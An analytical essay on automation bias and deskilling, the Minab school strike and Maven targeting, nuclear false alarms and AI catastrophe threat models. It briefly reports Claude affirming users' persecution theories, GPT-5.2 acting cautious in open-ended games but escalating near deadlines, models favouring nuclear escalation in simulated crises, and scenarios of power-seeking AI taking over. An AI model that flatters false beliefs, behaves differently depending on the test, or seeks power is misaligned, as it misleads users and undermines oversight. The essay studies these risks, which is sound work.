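If these figures held in practice, a doctor who overruled the system at random in half of the very hard cases would be right in only about 60 per cent of those cases. Overruling the system helps only if she can tell which answers are likely to be wrong.

Microsoft's comparison of its diagnostic tool MAI-DxO with doctors does not yet show that doctors should defer to the tool in a hospital. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, reports the news site TechCrunch's objection that specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases, and Microsoft compared the tool with neither. According to the same article, Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at a hospital in Boston.

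People also give good advice less weight as they tire of evaluating it. Wolczynski and colleagues had participants make a series of personal finance decisions with help from an AI that always gave sound advice. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted the advice less and less as the decisions went on. This decline was smaller when the AI advised on only some decisions, but participants who considered themselves less knowledgeable then tended to become less receptive. So a design that improves how one group uses AI advice may make another group use it worse.

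*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) describes another experiment, in which 377 Americans estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21. After an AI gave its opinion, participants moved their estimates towards it by an average of seven percentage points. They moved furthest when they had been confident and the AI contradicted them, so an AI's mistake could still sway a confident supervisor.

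The deadliest example of people disregarding a machine may be the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

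The US Navy's investigation gave a slightly different account. The system's recordings showed the aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported that it was descending and took it for an F-14 fighter. On this account, the crew misread correct data rather than overruling the system. The passengers might still have lived if the crew had paid more attention to that data.

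### Losing the skill to check

A supervisor who relies on a machine for long enough may lose the ability to work without it. The best-known evidence is a 2025 study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

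*Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study of 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before AI software was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent in the three months afterwards.

Other changes could have contributed to the fall. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI or report how long the doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urging caution about attributing the fall to AI alone. However, the later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and that difference alone should have raised the detection rate slightly.

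A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before the AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

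Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers tested them without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The Polish doctors' loss may therefore be temporary. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegians lost nothing because they had barely relied on software that did not help them. The trial also cannot rule out a moderate loss among them, because its margin of error runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two.

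The less experienced doctors' detection rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent while they had the AI. After its removal the rate was 36.3 per cent, but once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients, it was no better than at the start. The doctors had not learned from the software how to detect more on their own. A doctor who trained with AI from the first day might therefore never develop much skill at working without it.

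Using AI can be worthwhile even if people lose some skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomized trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without it. If AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when doctors use it, and lost skill lowers the rate by six when they don't, patients benefit on average as long as doctors use AI in more than about 43 per cent of examinations. This comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies, and it assumes that software failures are rare and scattered.

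Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Scientific American that there was "no established solution against deskilling right now".

### Over-reliance in ordinary conversations

Real conversations can show how people use AI when nobody has given them a task, which laboratory experiments cannot. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions published *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that might disempower people, meaning lead them to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that were not really their own, or act against their values.

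Anthropic reports that about one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort a person's beliefs. The figure was one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Milder cases occurred in between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each type. Although severe cases are rare, a service with ten million conversations a day would have about 7,700 daily with severe potential to distort beliefs.

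In some conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic partner and sent its wording almost unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying the message "wasn't me". In other conversations, Claude agreed with users' elaborate theories of persecution. The users mostly sought this guidance themselves and seldom questioned it, so many of these cases are closer to over-reliance than to hidden influence.

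Users' ratings would not be a reliable way to detect the problem. People rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favourably than average. Their ratings fell below average when they appeared to have acted on Claude's value judgments or scripts, but stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs and acted on them. A company that trained its models to earn high ratings could therefore encourage reliance that harms its users.

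Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Anthropic cannot say whether people's behaviour changed or different people were giving feedback. The study also relied on an AI model to classify conversations and could seldom confirm harm. It does not show how officials behave, since it covers consumer accounts and the highest rates were in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

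### The Post Office and Horizon

Institutions can cause disasters by trusting faulty software, even when it involves no AI. In 1999 the British Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system made by Fujitsu, in its branches. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office held the people who ran the branches responsible, and many paid the money out of their own savings. By 2015 courts had convicted more than 900 of them of theft, fraud or false accounting, based largely on Horizon's figures.

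Many had insisted that the software was wrong but could not examine the underlying data to prove it. For most of this period, courts in England and Wales presumed a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law that overturned hundreds of convictions at once. A public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

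Over-reliance explains only part of the Post Office scandal. Some people at the Post Office and Fujitsu knew the software had bugs, and the Post Office denied for years that Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely. Officials who hide evidence do not intend to prevent harm, and more accurate software would not change that.

The Horizon case supports the sceptics' claim that people can put too much trust in a machine even when it does not use AI. But it also suggests that AI could be harder to check. Investigators could in principle trace a false shortfall to a particular fault in Horizon's program, whereas a large AI model's judgment comes from billions of numbers, and even its developers often cannot say why it gave a particular answer.

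### From local errors to a catastrophe

A wrong diagnosis or a false accusation can ruin a life without threatening the world, but such mistakes become more dangerous when many institutions share the same system. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 1 per cent chance every year of a serious software failure. If they use separate systems that fail independently, about one hospital a year will have a failure, and the others can take its patients. If they all use the same system, the average number of failures is the same, but the hospitals may go decades without one and then all fail at once, leaving nowhere to send the patients.

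Shared software has already failed on a large scale. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals around the world. The failure was obvious, and most services recovered within days. An AI system that gave every hospital the same subtly wrong advice could do damage for much longer. After the Polish study, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre warned that an unsupervised AI could repeat its own mistakes on a massive scale. But once somebody finds a mistake in a shared system, its maker can correct every copy.

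The damage also depends on whether people can still do the work themselves. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. If the people who ran power grids or food distribution had lost their skills in the same way, a long failure of a shared system could endanger millions.

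*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks, including over-reliance. On average, the experts gave each risk more than a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even with practical safeguards. But "catastrophe" could mean either a million deaths or a financial loss of 100 billion dollars, and the second is far less than most people would call a global catastrophe. The figures are also summaries of opinion, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate the odds.

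Institutions can deliberately preserve some skills. Sharma and colleagues give celestial navigation as an example of a skill that people can lose without being disempowered, because they have satellite navigation. Yet the US Naval Academy resumed teaching it in 2015, nearly two decades after dropping it, partly because an enemy might jam the satellites. Preserving such a skill takes training time every year, and a hospital or power company under pressure to cut costs may decide it cannot afford the training.

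## Supervision under time pressure: the Minab school strike and nuclear crises

Supervisors who are skilled enough to catch a machine's mistakes may still lack the time to do so. This problem is acute in war, because armies gain by striking quickly and nobody can undo a mistaken attack. The main recent example is the missile strike on a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites press reports that the war was the first in which the US military used AI on a large scale to select targets.

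### The strike and its victims

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Iran fenced it off and converted it more than ten years ago, according to AP (2026), which reconstructed the attack from video, satellite images and interviews. On the morning of the attack, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and called parents to come and fetch their children. Some children were still waiting when explosions hit at least five buildings in the compound and the school collapsed.

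Counts of the dead vary. A resident told AP that by the end of the day, doctors at the local hospital estimated they had at least 108 bodies and thought this was too low. *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* (Yeung, 2026) reports that Iranian officials later gave a figure of at least 156, including 120 children and 26 teachers. Iranian state media eventually reported 168. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the toll at 175 or more. The best-documented count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks war casualties. It identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and estimates the total at 157 to 168.

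### What the public evidence establishes

The building was visibly a school. A satellite image from December 2025, published by Amnesty International (2026), shows people in front of it and a wall separating it from the base. The two had been separated for about ten years by then. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that images from 2013 show a single compound, and images taken three years later show a fence and a separate school entrance.

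There is also little doubt that the missile was American. Admiral Brad Cooper heads US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that on 19 May he said the military's own inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. In late June President Trump said, "I don't think it was us," and the government has still not accepted responsibility.

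In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. A State Department official told CNN that the administration did not find the report credible. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission concluded that the missile was aimed at the school building and was not a stray meant for the base next door. The people who chose the target may still not have known it was a school. Reuters' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the mission accused American forces of acting recklessly, which fits a failure to check what the building was.

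Finally, AI played a large part in the campaign as a whole. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Maven, a decision-support system made by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and lets staff plan a strike by clicking and dragging within a single program. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* says this condenses hours or days of work into minutes.

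### What officials have said about the unpublished inquiry

The military opened a formal inquiry in March, and AP reported at the start of July that investigators had finished much of the work. But according to a Bloomberg story recounted in *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), senior Pentagon officials intended in October to withhold the report until after the November elections. By contrast, when an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility and explained what had happened within a month. Because the Minab report has not been published, the account below comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists, and the report may contradict it.

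The American target database listed the school as part of a military site. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the building had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. But the tool was not linked to the target database, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

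The military also has an optional procedure called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a proposed target. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested vetting for this one. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

Most of the staff responsible for protecting civilians had gone. A 2022 US programme called for mapping where civilians were before an attack, but the Trump administration ended it in 2025 (Allam, 2026, *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*). Centcom's own civilian-harm team shrank from ten people to one (Zhang, 2026, *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*). A Pentagon office that had been updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites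 lost most of its staff and stopped that work. But Wes Bryant, who worked there, told AP that people in the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date.

The most detailed claims about AI come from a Bloomberg investigation in September 2026. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises it in a partisan newsletter, but the headline goes too far because the Pentagon has published no findings. According to the article, investigators found that over-reliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts contributed to the strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and staff had far less time to finalise targets than in past wars. Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the entry for Minab, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site.

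Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Recommending the site would be a more serious failure than not flagging an error, but nobody has published the system's records to confirm the report.

Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. But after the strike, it added a function to Maven that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers have missed.

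The role of Anthropic's Claude is even less certain. The Decoder says Claude, running inside Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* says a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive part in choosing targets.

### Did speed leave the reviewers with nothing to do?

Those who blame AI do not need to show that Maven mistook a school for a naval base. They can argue that it sped up the work until human approval meant very little:

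1. Maven let a limited staff prepare more than 1,000 targets for a single day.
2. At that pace, reviewers could not compare each site's record with recent images.
3. Some of them trusted Maven to notice outdated records, which Palantir says was not its job.
4. A reviewer with enough time would have seen that the building was a school.
5. So a person approved the strike, but the approval was not a real check.

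A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. That is the rate of attack, not the time spent on each decision, because staff had chosen many of the targets beforehand. If checking a site against recent images takes 15 minutes, which is a guess, a thousand sites take 250 hours. A team of ten could do that in a little over three working days, but one person would need more than six weeks. Many targets, such as missile launchers in open desert, need less time. On these figures, the staff cuts at Centcom added as much work per person as a tenfold increase in the number of targets would have.

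The fourth premise is the weakest. People had years to correct the entry and reviewed the building several times without doing so. Semafor's military sources said reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. More time helps only if reviewers use it to check evidence other than the faulty record.

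Others conclude that AI was incidental. According to Lawfare's analysis, the fault lay in the Pentagon's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, which the military could have improved with tools it already had. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the project that produced Maven, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting profession had withered over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work.

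### The Belgrade embassy

The best evidence for this view is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, a mistake that people made without AI. An American bomber hit the embassy on 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, and killed three Chinese journalists. In July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the intended target was the nearby headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. A CIA officer had estimated the headquarters' position from its street address, using a method too crude for aiming bombs. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the American databases still gave its old location.

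The reviews that followed could not catch the mistake because they checked the target against the same databases. One intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and told colleagues, but the people who could have stopped the attack never acted on his concern. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

The Belgrade mistake closely resembles the one at Minab. In both cases, a record had been out of date for years, and somebody noticed a problem, but the warning did not reach those in charge. High volume cannot explain the Belgrade mistake, because the CIA proposed only that one target during the war. A slow human process can therefore produce the same kind of error. But one case doesn't show how often such errors happen, and a system that lets an army attack ten times as many sites may also lead it to hit ten times as many misidentified ones.

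### What would settle it

The disagreement comes down to what would have happened at Minab if the staff had worked at the pace of an earlier war with the same outdated entry. They might have struck the school anyway, as at Belgrade. They might have noticed the playground markings and brightly painted walls that satellite images had shown since 2018. Or they might never have got as far down the list as a minor naval site on the first day. Investigators could narrow this down with records that the military presumably holds:

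| Evidence | Would point to AI speed | Would point to the old record and weak institutions |
|---|---|---|
| How the site came onto the strike list | Planners took it from Maven's suggestions shortly before the attack | Planners had put it there years earlier |
| How long reviewers looked at it | Much less time than in earlier campaigns | About as long as in earlier campaigns |
| Why nobody checked recent images | They had no time to | The rules did not require it, or nobody was left to do it |
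| Other mistaken strikes in the war | More common among targets approved in a hurry | Equally common wherever records were old |

Some of this may emerge without the Pentagon's report. The inspectors general of the Pentagon, the State Department and the US aid agency are separately reviewing the war, according to *Pentagon inspector general leading oversight of Iran war* (Brest, 2026).

The evidence about the outdated record is currently much stronger, because several news organisations agree on it, while the claim that speed and reliance on AI contributed depends mainly on Bloomberg's reporting. Both explanations could be true. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the main danger of AI in targeting is that it amplifies failures an institution already has. An outdated database entry does harm only when somebody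 acts on it, and Maven helped the military act on far more entries in a day.

Maven's accuracy at recognising objects in images, which is cited in this debate, is less relevant to the Minab strike than it looks, because the mistake there was already in the written record. Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, Air Force Times reports. But a system that recognised every object perfectly could still have passed the mistake on.

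AI might also have prevented the strike. Some targeting experts told the *Los Angeles Times* that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and pass any anomalies to a person. Centcom has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Such checks would probably catch many outdated entries, but they could also make automation bias worse.

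### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

A false warning of nuclear attack could start a war that kills hundreds of millions of people, far more than die when a military strikes the wrong building. Officers would also have less time to check whether the warning is real. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a nearby submarine may take half that or less. Once officers have detected and assessed an attack, a leader who wants to launch before the warheads arrive may have only a few minutes to decide.

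Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a bunker near Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers reported that the United States had launched a missile, then four more, and rated the warning as highly reliable. Tension was already high because three weeks earlier Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the alarm was real, and he reported a malfunction. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the false alarm.

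Petrov gave several reasons in later interviews. He expected a real American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, since five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate. Ground radar, which worked independently of the satellites, showed nothing. He also knew the satellite system was new and suspected the military had rushed it into service. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought a career soldier in his place might simply have passed the alarm on. But he said he had never been certain, and he put the odds that the attack was real at about even.

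Petrov had no authority to launch anything, his superiors might well have doubted the alarm too, and most of the details come from his own account many years later, so it is easy to exaggerate what he did. But the case does show how a person can be a real check on a machine. Petrov had a second source of evidence and an idea of what a genuine attack would look like, and he understood how his equipment could fail. He also had a few minutes to think and was willing to contradict the computer.

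Better software might have recognised the reflected sunlight and not raised the alarm. This is a serious argument for using AI in early warning, since fewer false alarms mean fewer chances of a mistaken war. But software is dangerous when it merges all the evidence into a single assessment. Suppose a satellite network and a radar network each give a false alarm on one night in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both will do so on the same night about once in 2,700 years. But if a program treats faint radar echoes as missiles because the satellites have already reported a launch, a double alarm could happen about every three years. An officer who sees only the program's conclusion, "attack confirmed by two sources", can't tell whether the radar reading was independent of the satellite report.

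### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Leaders may also want AI's advice on how to respond in a crisis. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the heads of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose what it would actually do, so it could bluff. The choices ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the simulation sometimes made an action more severe than the model had intended.

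At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and intended for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model surrendered or made concessions, even when it was losing, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Threats provoked escalation more often than they made the opponent back down.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. It was restrained in games with no fixed end and lost to rivals that exploited this. When games had a deadline, it escalated sharply as the end approached and won most of them. Testing it only in open-ended games would have made it seem much more cautious than it was.

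These results are weak evidence about what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis. The models were playing to win a game in which nobody could die, and may have treated it as just a game. They played only 21 games, and the frequent use of nuclear weapons may partly reflect the rules, the built-in accidents and the menu of choices. Newer models have since replaced the three that were tested. The models also made the decisions themselves, whereas any government would presumably have them advise a person. The most important limitation is that Payne had no human players in the same game, so we can't tell from his figures whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been.

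Max Lamparth and colleagues made that comparison, with older models and a different crisis, in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). In teams, 214 national security experts played a war game about a fictional confrontation between the United States and China, and language models played the same game. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts', but the models could be more aggressive, and the differences depended on the model and how the researchers had set it up. When a model simulated a discussion among the players, the simulated players agreed with one another far too easily. Telling the model that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the outcome.

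That last result matters for governments that want AI to predict an opponent, because a model that produces much the same decisions for a pacifist and a sociopath would poorly predict how a particular foreign leader will react. But the study did not test the more relevant arrangement, in which a model advises experts who make the decision. A slightly too aggressive model might do no harm if the experts discount its advice, but it might do a great deal of harm if they have ten minutes to decide and no other analysis.

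### Promises of human control

Governments have responded mainly by promising that people will stay in charge. The oldest of these promises concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control that decision. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, but neither account set out a way to verify it.

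Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks, so the meeting's only specific commitment on military decisions rests on Bessent's spoken account.

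Even a written and verified version would have had limited effect at Minab. "Involved" could describe an officer who spent an hour studying recent satellite images, or one who quickly approved a list of 200 sites. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision on the school. If he is right, the attack complied with the principle Bessent described.

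A promise of human control does rule out one danger, that of a machine starting a war with no person involved. A person can refuse a senseless order, and has a reason to be careful if they expect to be held responsible. The promise would be more useful if it covered the steps before the decision, as the American review does by mentioning "informing" the president. By the time a leader decides, other people and their software have already determined which options and evidence the leader will see.

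### Why a human decision may not be an independent one

The Belgrade case had many human reviewers under no great time pressure, but their judgment was not independent because they checked one database against another that contained the same mistake. An officer who approves Maven's suggestion after reading Maven's summary is in much the same position, even if the system isn't manipulating anyone.

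Time pressure weakens supervision because approving a target is quicker than rejecting it. An officer can approve a target with a click, but to reject it she may have to find the evidence, explain herself to a superior and hold up an operation. If she has a minute for each target, she will tend to reject only those that look wrong at first glance, so she will probably miss an old record that calls a school a naval building.

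Militaries could make approval more independent. They could require a recent image from outside the target database before anyone strikes a building, and record how long each reviewer looked at the image. They could also plant errors in target lists during exercises, as airports do with luggage scans. A warning system could show the satellite and radar readings separately before it combines them. Each of these measures takes time, and a mobile missile launcher may move before the check is complete.

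A government can give its leader more time to decide in a nuclear crisis by deploying missile submarines beforehand. These submarines are very hard to find, so a country that has them can absorb a first strike and still retaliate. Its leader doesn't have to launch on a warning that may be false, and can wait until a warhead has exploded. This works only if the leader is willing to wait, and an adviser, human or artificial, can persuade the leader not to by insisting that the next five minutes are the last chance to launch the land-based missiles before they are destroyed.

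## How separate harms could add up to a catastrophe

Most harms that people have linked to supervised AI so far have been local. The strike on the Minab school killed about 160 people, and it would take about 6,000 disasters of that size to kill a million. Local failures could become a global catastrophe only if they spread or worsened one another faster than people could repair the damage.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) breaks the path from a first failure to an existential catastrophe into steps, each of which needs its own evidence. The failure must have serious effects, the effects must spread widely, attempts to stop them must fail, and people must then be unable to rebuild.

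The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 followed the early steps but not the last. A software bug silenced the alarms in an Ohio control room, so the operators did not realise that power lines were failing. The failure spread until about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power. Engineers restored most of the supply within two days.

### The polycrisis model

A polycrisis is a set of crises that make one another worse. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, asks whether AI could cause one severe enough to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, expects AI to become much more capable and more widely used, but assumes that the coming decades will otherwise resemble the present in three ways:

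- Many people, governments and companies share power, so nobody can defy all the others.
- Change speeds up, but people can still follow it, if necessary with the help of AI tools.
- AI agents become common, but none has an insatiable goal, like the imaginary machine that conquers the world to make more paperclips.

These assumptions leave humans in charge at the start. The argument then makes three claims:

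1. AI will cause several different kinds of harm.
2. These harms will interact, doing much more damage together than the sum of what each would do alone.
3. The total will be large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

For the first claim, Bales lists cyberattacks, surveillance, disinformation, new weapons, accidents, lower wages or unemployment, and the concentration of wealth and power. Some of these are already happening, so this is the best-supported claim. But each harm may be modest by itself. Bales's example of a costly cyberattack is WannaCry, which hit Britain's health service in 2017 and cost it £92 million.

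The second claim, that harms can make each other worse, matters most. Suppose an attack on hospital computers would normally kill 100 people, and an epidemic would kill 1,000 if the hospitals were working. If both happened at once, patients would have nowhere to go and perhaps 3,000 would die. In this invented example, the interaction causes the extra 1,900 deaths.

Bales suggests that we should expect such interactions because some harms weaken a society's ability to deal with any others. Inequality can cause unrest that weakens the state. Repeated emergencies use up money, staff and patience, as Covid did in British hospitals. Rich people can protect themselves, for instance by using private hospitals, so they have less reason to fix what is broken. Disinformation makes it harder for people to agree on what the problem is.

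### One chain of harms, step by step

Bales briefly describes a loop in which disinformation disrupts society, the disruption costs jobs, and unemployed people feel alienated and become easier to deceive. Combined with some of the other interactions in the model, it could run like this:

1. Companies automate office work faster than people can retrain, and unemployment rises.
2. People who have lost their jobs feel alienated and are more likely to believe disinformation, which AI makes cheap to produce.
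3. Many stop trusting the government, which then struggles to win support for retraining schemes or rules on AI.
4. Criminals use AI to shut down public hospitals. Officials busy with unrest respond slowly, and many people ignore their instructions.
5. The wealthy go to private hospitals and put little pressure on the government to repair the public ones.
6. The disruption costs more jobs, which leads back to step 2.

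People direct the AI at every stage of this chain, and some of them, such as the employers, mean no harm.

Some of these links are better supported than others. Bales cites historical work by Peter Turchin, and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, as evidence for the link between inequality and unrest. Step 1 is less certain, because AI may also create new jobs or make workers more productive. On step 2, Bales accepts that disinformation campaigns have probably had little effect on elections so far.

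Even if every link holds, the loop may fade out. Suppose the first round does one unit of harm and each later round does *r* times as much as the one before. If *r* is less than 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

The loop doubles the original harm when *r* is 0.5 and multiplies it by ten when *r* is 0.9. If *r* is 1 or more, the harm keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Bales says that loops are most worrying when they weaken slowly or not at all, but does not estimate how strong they would be. A government that restored the hospitals within days would make *r* smaller.

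For the third claim, Bales describes three ways a weakened society could suffer an existential catastrophe. A few people, companies or states could gain power and keep it indefinitely. Control could pass to competing AI systems that serve narrow interests or pursue measurable targets such as economic growth, with no human in overall control. Finally, AI systems that seek power could take over a society too disorganised to stop them. Bales drops the three starting assumptions at this stage because they describe only how the process begins.

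The second and third claims are in tension, because the interactions weaken governments but a permanent dictatorship needs a strong one. Bales answers that some states could weaken while others grow stronger, or that coup leaders could seize a weak state and then rebuild its power. Either could happen, but each adds another uncertain step to the argument.

### Repeated shocks and a final trigger

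In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) proposes a similar path, the "accumulative hypothesis", in which many smaller disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She contrasts this with the "decisive" catastrophe described in most writing on the subject, in which a superintelligent machine suddenly destroys or overpowers humanity.

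Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, people trust neither the news nor their governments, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into wars while governments are too busy at home to cooperate.

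The final shock in a catastrophe need not be unusually large. Suppose a society has 100 points of resilience, each shock removes 20, and the society repairs 5 a month. If shocks come every four months, it always recovers fully. If they come every three months, it has 5 fewer points before each shock than before the previous one, and the seventeenth shock, four years after the first, removes the last 20 points. These figures are invented, but they show that the speed of repair matters as much as the size of the shocks.

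Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Greece, for example, lost writing after about 1200 BC and went without it for about four centuries, but then recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, so a local crisis can quickly become global, as Covid did. This interconnection is a good reason to think a collapse could spread widely, but a weaker reason to think it would be permanent, because it also lets countries help each other. Countries were exporting Covid vaccines within about a year of the first outbreak.

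### Institutions that stop needing people

Disaster might also come without an acute crisis. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they cannot run without them. People influence institutions deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, but also because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, workers have received about 60 per cent of national output for over a century, which gives businesses a reason to make what workers want.

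If AI does most of the work, this second kind of influence disappears and the first weakens. Suppose a bank lets an AI system approve small loans because its rivals do so and are faster. Later it lets the system approve large loans, then make investments. Eventually the regulator also uses AI, because its staff can't keep up with the market. A competent person approved each change for a sensible reason, and any bank that refused would have lost customers. Together, these changes leave AI running the financial system, although nobody decided that it should.

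Kulveit and colleagues expect the obvious remedies to create new problems. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but people would then rely on a state that no longer needed their taxes. They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which can ignore their citizens. The comparison is helpful but not decisive. Norway has enormous oil revenues and is still a democracy, perhaps because it was one before it found oil.

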